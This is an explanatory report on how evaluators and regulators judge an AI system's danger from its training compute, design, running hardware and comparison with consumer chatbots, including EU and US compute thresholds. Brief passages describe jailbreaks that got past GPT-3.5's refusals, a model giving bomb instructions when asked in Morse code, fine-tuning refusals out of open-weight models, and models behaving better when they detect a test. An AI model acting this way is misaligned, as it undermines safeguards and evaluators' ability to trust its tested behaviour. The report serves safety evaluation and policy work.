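# Judging an AI system's danger from its hardware, its design and comparison with consumer chatbots

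## What evaluators ask about an unfamiliar AI system

AI evaluators judge whether an AI system could do serious harm, usually before its maker releases it. They work for AI companies, government institutes and independent laboratories, and most of the systems they see are language models, programs that respond to text with more text, computer code or commands to other software. They seldom have direct evidence of what an unfamiliar system will do in the world, so they often start by asking how much hardware it used, how advanced its design is, and whether it can do anything that chatbots already on the market cannot. If a system used little hardware, follows a known design and does no more than a popular chatbot, evaluating it seems less urgent. These questions are a sensible start, but the answers don't measure danger itself.

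A hypothetical company announces a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model runs on one gaming graphics card, and the company claims it has a new architecture. An evaluator who knows little else cannot interpret this information without some account of how such a model is made.

### How developers build and run a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It reads a series of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The parameters are the numbers in that computation that are adjusted during training. The architecture is the plan for how the parameters connect and in what order the computation runs. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer,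 which weighs which parts of a text matter most at each step. A company that claims to have a new architecture is claiming to have departed from the usual plan, but people use the phrase for anything from a fresh design to a small change in how the parts connect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 contributors, describes pre-training as the most computation-heavy stage of development. The model's parameters start as random numbers. The developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, these shifts give the model a broad store of facts and skills. According to the report, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training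 compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The gaming card in the example only runs the finished model, which may have needed thousands of chips to train.

Post-training then makes the raw model useful. It can include fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length, typically in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Someone who knows only the example model's parameter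 and token counts cannot tell whether its maker did any of this.

Running a finished model is called inference, and inference compute is the FLOP used each time. A reasoning model uses more of it because its working is a long string of tokens. Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that a model can run a program, read the error message and try again. The public usually uses a whole product rather than a model alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose model that a company offers to the public as a product, together with its safeguards, so comparing a new system with one means comparing it with the safeguards too.

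Companies differ in how much of a model they release. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels, from models that no outsider can access, through apps and programming interfaces, to the full release of parameters, data and code. The important distinction for an evaluator is whether the company releases the parameters, which engineers often call "weights". An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

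### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which people tend to use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a property of a system that could cause harm, regardless of who has access to the system or what safeguards are in place. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given access, intent and safeguards. The pairing of likelihood with severity comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Another international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prioritize the narrower definition for advanced AI, where the main aim is to protect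 people.

Suppose the example model is good at finding exploitable flaws in other people's software, which is a hazard. If the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access, it can require an account, filter requests, read the logs, cut off a customer, and repair a weakness for every user at once. If it posts the parameters for free download, it gives up these controls. Bengio and colleagues explain that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model, because whoever holds the parameters can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, and no one can recall the copies. The hazard is the same in both cases because the 32 billion parameters are the same, but the risk depends on how the company releases them.

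The download is not always dangerous. Bengio and colleagues grant that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip out safeguards, and their concern is with the highly motivated few. If a comparable model is already free to download, the marginal risk, meaning the risk this release adds over a stated baseline, could be small. The service is not always safe either, since thieves might take the parameters from the company's servers, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

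### Capability, propensity and access

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By this definition, a system can have a capability that it tends not to use. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, illustrates the difference with GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT. It usually declined requests for harmful content, but it was still capable of producing that content and did so when users found wording that got around its refusals, known as a jailbreak.

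Evaluators need to know both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that capability tests help assess the hazard, but that estimating the likelihood of harm also requires testing the system's inclinations. It gives an example of a tendency that researchers discovered only after release, in a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

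Evidence suggests that how good a model is and how well it behaves have to be measured separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested models as agents with tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety score. General quality therefore accounts for about one percent of the variation in safety scores, so an evaluator can infer almost nothing about a model's behavior from it. Safety scores also varied by subject and were worse in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself), which makes any single score for propensity, or how a model tends to behave, suspect. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports something similar for less dangerous traits, such as risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in those traits led to predictable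 differences in performance.

Propensity is also hard to measure. The easy method is to describe a situation to the model, ask for a response and grade it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring behaviour in real deployments from such answers. Writing a sentence about a situation is different from operating software in one. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct under test may not carry over.

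Access means who can use the system. Researchers use the term affordances for the resources the system itself can use, such as an internet connection or an email account. A model may be able to write to strangers and make arrangements with them, but, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out, it cannot use that ability until someone connects it to the infrastructure for sending mail.

Access also determines how much an evaluator can rely on propensity. While the example model stays on its maker's servers, its trained habit of refusing is a real but imperfect barrier. Once outsiders can retrain the model, they can change that habit, so an evaluator should give most weight to capability.

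### Where the three questions fall on the path to harm

Sharkey and colleagues trace the effects of AI systems back through a chain of causes. Training uses computation, algorithms and data to produce a system's architecture and parameters, which give it certain capabilities and propensities. Affordances determine which capabilities the system uses, which leads to its behaviour and then to its effects on the world. The evaluator's three questions deal mainly with the part of this chain before behaviour.

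Hardware matters both when a model is trained and when it is run. Developers have generally got more capable models by using more compute in training, which is why some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount. The chip that a finished model needs affects who can run it, so the gaming card in the example is evidence about access. Someone who is reassured to hear that "it only takes one graphics card" has confused the hardware needed to run the model with the compute used to train it.

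The design question covers the architecture and the training method. A more efficient algorithm gets more out of the same chips, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for the algorithm's efficiency. A calculation from 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens will underestimate the model's capability if the company's new architecture really is more efficient, but needs no adjustment if that claim is only marketing.

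Comparison with consumer chatbots is the method most closely tied to harm, because it concerns capability directly. The chatbot is the baseline, meaning the tool or state of the world with which evaluators compare the system. Evaluators most want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the system than without it, but they usually have only test scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that such scores alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. A model's scores can also vary because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, capabilities depend on context, prompting and attached tools.

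None of the three comparisons measures harm. For deliberate misuse to do damage, someone has to want the damage, get hold of the system, draw out the capability, act on it, and get past the victim's defences. The comparisons cover very little of that sequence. Touzet and colleagues make this objection specifically to capability scores, which they regard as proxies for hazard. Estimating risk from a score also requires estimating the likelihood and amount of harm. By the same logic, training compute and architecture are a step further removed from risk, because they are proxies for capability.

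Indirect evidence of danger is still worth having, mostly because it comes early, provided nobody mistakes it for direct evidence. The direct evidence would be harm itself, which arrives long after the decision to release the system. An evaluator can count chips before a model exists, and can read a design document and run tests before any outsider has used the model.

### What a system does now and what it could do after upgrades

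A real system's circumstances rarely stay fixed. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's contextual capabilities, which it has in its present circumstances, from its reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with resources it could obtain from there. In their example, a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator and get the sum right without any change to its parameters.

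People can extend a system's reach much further than the system can by itself. In the broader sense that matters for judging danger, reachable capability is what a system could do after upgrades that someone has the means to make. A model's owner might give it reasoning training, distil a stronger model's outputs into it, build it a better scaffold, or let it compute for longer on each question. Researchers sometimes measure such an upgrade by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international-affairs think tank, published an argument that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from their scaffolds and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the underlying models. If so, an evaluator who looks only at the underlying model will miss a growing share of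 what the system can do.

Much then depends on who can upgrade the system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes of attack or fail to bring out everything a system can do. Evaluators can partly make up for this if they have better tools and models than an attacker. When the parameters are public, they lose that advantage, and the attacker can take as long as needed.

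A test of the example model in the week of its release would therefore describe one combination of parameters, scaffold and inference compute. If the parameters stay on the company's servers, the company decides when to change that combination and can call the evaluators back first. If the parameters are on a download site, anyone with a gaming graphics card can start changing it the same day, without having to tell the evaluators.

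## Training compute: how it is counted and what it predicts

The company behind the example model has not said how much compute it used in training, but its announcement gives enough information for a rough estimate. Evaluators can often make such an estimate before they can run any tests, and legislators in Europe and the United States have used training compute to pick out models that need closer attention. The estimate is a fairly reliable count of the arithmetic done in training but a much weaker guide to danger. Most of the debate is about whether it is good enough for initial screening.

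### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model itself. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. During training it then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, so the total is six:

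training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the example model, 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a 3 followed by 24 zeros. The formula omits some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of comparing tokens with one another in long texts. The token count must include repeats, so a document the developer used twice counts twice.

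The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100 percent because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations at peak speed, or about 7.5 × 10^19 at a more realistic 40 percent utilisation. At that utilisation, training the example model would take about 3,800 of these chips ten weeks, and would take a single chip more than 700 years.

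DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough information about its V3 model in a December 2024 technical report for outsiders to try both methods. V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. The formula should include only the active parameters, because the rest are not used in the computation for that token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

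DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on the Nvidia H800. At the chip's peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, that is enough time for 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The two methods therefore agree if utilisation was about 35 percent, which is plausible for a large training run. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was about 17 percent. Anyone who assumes a typical utilisation without checking which peak speed it refers to can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

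An error of that size matters little when models differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but a wrong parameter count can cause a much larger one. The company in the example did not say whether all 32 billion parameters are active. If the model were a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, its training compute would be 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the first estimate.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that regulators require developers to report both estimates. A large gap between them could be a sign of misreporting. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring compute across different architectures and ways of training, so an honest developer could also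 report figures that don't match.

### The legal thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Heim and Koessler explain, companies had to notify the US government about such models, report how they protected the parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a transparency and safety law for developers of the most advanced models. Under SB 53, the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

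The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. The law presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue against the classification at the same time.

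A lower compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines define them as models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. The Commission can also consider benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, and which tools it has access to. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Other criteria are the number of registered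 end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model.

The 10^25 figure dates from 2023, and many people want to change it. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can revise the figure on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, though tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

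The EU then amended other parts of the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the July 2026 changes gave organisations more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, shows that these obligations took effect in August 2025 and that developers could be fined from a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a new threshold or designated any model below the existing one.

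If all of its parameters are active, the example model is well above the 10^23 FLOP figure and at 29 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company would therefore have the basic EU obligations of a general-purpose developer, such as publishing a summary of its training data, but would avoid the heavier ones unless the Commission designated the model. To reach the EU threshold with the same number of parameters, the company would have had to train the model on about 52 trillion tokens. The model would be far below California's threshold.

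### What compute predicts

Legislators chose training compute because of scaling laws, which are statistical regularities between the compute that goes into pre-training and the model's loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known scaling law in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

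Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and tokens, which takes more compute.

For the example model, the formula gives a loss of about 1.88. If the company had used ten times as much compute and split the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the loss would have been about 1.82. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would then have risen from about 15 percent to about 16 percent. These figures are only a rough extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models trained on less data. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but nobody can tell from a change of 0.06 whether the model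 has learned to find flaws in software.

Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, which is enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks. But compute does not reliably predict performance on any one task, and many of the hazards evaluators look for are specific skills. An estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore gives them some idea of how good the example model is in general, but much less idea of how good it is at attacking a computer network.

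Heim and Koessler also point out that progress is sometimes uneven. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although in some of those cases performance recovered with further scaling. On other tasks, ability seems to jump after a small improvement in loss. Part of the jump can come from how researchers score the test. If only an exactly correct answer earns a point, a model can get steadily closer to the answer for a long time without its score changing.

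### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to find the general-purpose models that deserve attention, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards those models need. They do not claim that training compute measures danger. A measure used to find these models has to be inexpensive, available early and hard to manipulate.

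The most important advantage of training compute as a measure is that developers can calculate it in advance, because they have to reserve thousands of chips and budget millions of dollars before a large training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify regulators three to four weeks before training begins. Regulators would learn little about the model's risks at that point, since the model would not exist yet, but they could prepare staff and equipment. Developers could also strengthen their security before there were any parameters to steal.

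Outsiders can also check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A cloud company can work out the maximum number of operations from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or architecture. Verification is harder when a developer owns its chips or trains in another country. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. They suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and protect whistleblowers.

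Training compute is difficult to manipulate because, with a given architecture and training method, using less of it usually produces a worse model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a company could make its model do worse on that benchmark without making it much less useful. But a company can also change its training method, and some methods move much of the compute out of the run that regulators count.

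Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so compute thresholds rarely affect small organisations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed an optimistic rental price for chips and excluded the cost of staff and earlier experiments. A university group is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident, although this becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper.

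Other regulators already work this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments begin by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds some level. The agency studies the site in more depth only if it does. A high concentration is a reasonable basis for deciding which sites to study, though it doesn't prove that wildlife is suffering.

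### The weak link between compute and risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 paper that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first point. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect.

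Suppose that each of the three correlations in such a chain is 0.8, which is high, and that the relationships are linear with independent errors. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured the last correlation well enough to replace it. Risk also depends on intentions and defences, which have nothing to do with how a developer trained a model.

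Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. A correlation of this kind would be a very bad basis for deciding which models a company could release, but for deciding which models experts examine first, it only has to be better than the alternatives. They note that the AI Act and the 2023 US order mostly used thresholds to trigger reporting and evaluation duties, and left decisions about safeguards until more evidence was available. Their reply seems sufficient provided that models above the threshold are seriously evaluated and nobody treats a model below it as having passed an evaluation. The example company could truthfully announce that its model is "below the EU's systemic-risk threshold", and many readers would take this to mean that someone had found it safe.

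The objection that a fixed compute threshold becomes obsolete is stronger. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024. If it kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs in 2026 would use 64 times as much compute as the largest in 2023. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are no longer close to the frontier. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models below the threshold become more capable.

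Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold in response to these trends depends on what it is for. A regulator who wants early notice of new capabilities should raise it as the frontier advances. To catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, the regulator would have to lower it as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They also mention the alternative of setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. Years of argument do not appear to have changed the EU's threshold, which suggests that setting it automatically has some merit.

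A FLOP count also leaves out what kind of material a model handles and how many people use it. A video generator and a chatbot could have the same training compute and pose quite different risks. A mediocre model in millions of workplaces could do more damage through ordinary errors than a better model that only a few laboratories use. California's expert working group on frontier AI, whose 2025 report preceded SB 53, advised legislators to combine compute with other metrics. The EU's Annex XIII does this by including the types of input and output and the number of users. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, but note that nobody knows this number before release, so it can't help at the earliest stage.

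CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes the more legal objection that rules based on compute thresholds depart significantly from the AI Act's technological neutrality. The EU originally built the Act around a technologically neutral definition of AI systems and the context in which people use them. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models that relied on compute thresholds. CERRE is right about the departure, and the law may age badly if developers stop getting better models from larger training runs. But a company can calculate for itself whether it meets a compute threshold, whereas a neutral standard such as "advanced capabilities" would leave the company and the regulator arguing about which tests to use.

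### Compute that nobody counts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter jointly published a criticism of the count itself. They argue that the usual count leaves out a growing share of the compute that makes models capable. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, so a developer's other methods made little difference to the total. Developers now use several other methods that can need a great deal of compute.

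Distillation is the clearest case of training compute being undercounted. The smaller "student" model often learns to imitate the probabilities that the larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token, which teaches it more per token than the text alone would. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. A full count would include the compute for training the teacher, running it to produce the probabilities, and training the student, but regulators typically count only the student's training.

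The difference could put the example model over the EU threshold. Suppose its maker first trained a teacher with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since there is no backward step. If the teacher processed all of the student's training data, this would add 2 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the student's own 2.9 × 10^24, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The announcement would list 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens whether or not the maker had used a teacher.

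It is not obvious that all of the teacher's compute belongs in the student's count. If a company distilled ten students from one teacher, it would be strange to count the teacher's training ten times when estimating the company's total compute. But the teacher's training does matter when estimating what each student can do, so a single legal figure cannot serve both purposes well.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, the developers of phi-4 used compute equal to about 25 percent of its pre-training budget to generate synthetic data, although phi-4 is an extreme case. The AI Act's Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the count, whereas the 2023 US order did not. The EU's wording still may not cover every way one model can prepare material for another. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 used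 models to create whole training environments, with tools, tasks and rules for marking the results. Developers also use models to judge existing text and filter out the worst of it.

The usual total also leaves out all the compute used for reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Their quality affects what the main model learns, and a developer may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

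A developer who starts from someone else's open-weight model also benefits from the compute used to train it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 17 billion active parameters. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. At a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent utilisation, those chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks. Assuming for illustration that the original developer trained Qwen3.5-397B on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much.

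On the team's own set of tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for the Qwen model to 78.5 for Thomson, close to the 79.5 of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading commercial model. The tests gave a lot of weight to legal and tax work, the team's speciality, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Even so, the result shows why the size of a developer's own training run can be a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is.

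Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's parameters, and then make specific exclusions. Heim, one of those colleagues, had recommended almost the opposite with Koessler a year earlier, in 2024. They wanted to count only pre-training, arguing that researchers had established scaling laws only for that stage, that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that measuring compute again for every modified version would be impractical.

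The second of these reasons has weakened the most. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of DeepSeek's compute budget for R1, a reasoning model, and they admit that they would probably not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. The argument from scaling laws is still good. If a FLOP of reasoning training improves a model more than a FLOP of pre-training, as Epoch AI believes, then adding the two gives a larger number but not a much better prediction. The practical difficulty also remains, particularly when a company fine-tunes a model it did not make.

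Epoch AI and its co-authors do not want regulators to abandon compute. They point out that developers decide roughly how to allocate it before training, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it allows comparison between organisations. They also expect the developers who spend the most on compute to keep producing the most advanced capabilities. If they are right, a compute threshold can still identify most frontier models. It will be least reliable for models just behind the frontier, which can learn from frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The example model could easily be one of these.

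### False alarms and misses

A compute threshold produces a false alarm when a harmless model falls above it and a miss when a dangerous model falls below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than flagging a harmless one. After a false alarm, the developer loses some time and money while experts examine the model and find little to worry about. Heim and Koessler would let developers drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. A model that the filter misses may never be examined further, and if the developer has released its parameters for download, nobody can withdraw them once the mistake is discovered.

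A regulator can estimate how many false alarms are worth accepting. Let p be the probability that a selected model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if nobody examined it, e the chance that an evaluation would prevent that harm, and c the cost of the evaluation. Examining the model is worthwhile if p × e × H is greater than c. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and has a 50 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of harm. It is then worthwhile if p is above 0.2 percent, so the regulator could accept 499 false alarms for each dangerous model. These numbers are made up, but many false alarms are worth accepting whenever the possible harm is much larger than the cost of checking.

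The calculation assumes that the regulator can examine every model it selects. Erben and colleagues think this is unrealistic for the EU, and it is their main reason for recommending 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would prefer regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a regulator has only enough experts to evaluate 20 models thoroughly, a list of 60 would force it to check models superficially or make some of them wait. A dangerous model could then be missed in a superficial check or released before its evaluation.

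But a higher threshold also leaves more models that no one has to examine. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power of designation to deal with the exceptions, which works only if officials look for models below the threshold and have some means other than compute of recognising them. Small models trained on biological data are the best-known example, and the 2023 US order gave them a separate, much lower threshold. A general-purpose model that got its abilities from a teacher model would be harder to spot, because its developer doesn't have to mention the teacher.

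At 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the example model would probably be well behind the most advanced models, and a regulator with a small staff could reasonably examine others first. An evaluator already examining it should ask the company whether all 32 billion parameters are active, whether it started from an existing model, and whether another model supplied any of the training data. The evaluator should also ask for the total chip-hours. The announced figures imply about two million hours on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, at 40 percent utilisation. If the company used five million, it did a lot of work that it didn't announce, and the capability tests should start sooner.

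## The hardware needed to run a model

One gaming graphics card can run the example model, although training it took 3,800 data-centre chips ten weeks. Training had to process 15 trillion tokens, while a user only needs the model to process one conversation. The machine that runs a model is therefore poor evidence of its training compute, but it limits how many parameters the model can have. The hardware a model needs also affects who can use a copy.

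### How much memory a model takes

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in memory that the chip can read quickly. Most of that memory holds the parameters:

memory for parameters (in bytes) = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the example model needs 64 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB. To make the model fit, its maker or a user has to round the parameters to less precise numbers (quantisation). At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the parameters take 16 GB. The claim that the model "runs on one gaming card" is therefore true only of a quantised version.

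Compression makes a model slightly worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss at 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, scored the leading models at 57 to 60 in April 2026.

A running model needs memory for more than its parameters. Epoch AI estimated the largest models that fit on gaming cards, using a more realistic 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit compression. It allowed about 7 GB for the model's stored intermediate results on 8,000 tokens of text, and about 2 GB for other software. On these assumptions the example model needs about 26.5 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card but not on the 24 GB card that preceded it. If the model reasoned for 20,000 tokens, the stored results would grow to about 16 GB and the total to more than 35 GB, so the user would have to compress those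 results too.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but they need memory for all of them because different tokens use different parameters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to Artificial Analysis. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as the example model, but its parameters fill 500 GB at 4 bits. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that the Meta model needs 1 TB of memory, and that four desktop computers with that much between them cost roughly $38,000 in total. By comparison, the gaming card costs less than $2,500.

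These limits are limits on speed. For every new token, the chip has to read all the active parameters. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB per second from its own memory, so it could produce at most about 100 tokens per second with the compressed example model. A program can also leave parameters on a disk and fetch them when needed, but disks are far slower. If it had to read 16 GB per token at 10 GB per second, a thousand-word answer would take more than half an hour. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, described software that runs a 1.5 TB model slowly with only 25 GB of memory. Slow output may still be acceptable to someone who needs only one good answer by the next day.

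### How far models on gaming cards trail the frontier

In general, a model that fits on one card is less capable than the best models in data centres. Epoch AI estimated the difference by comparing the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters while the 24 GB card was the best available, and at 40 billion after the 32 GB card came out. The small models included Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The frontier models ranged from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and included versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each group's top scores over time, then calculated the gap between the two trends.

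| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
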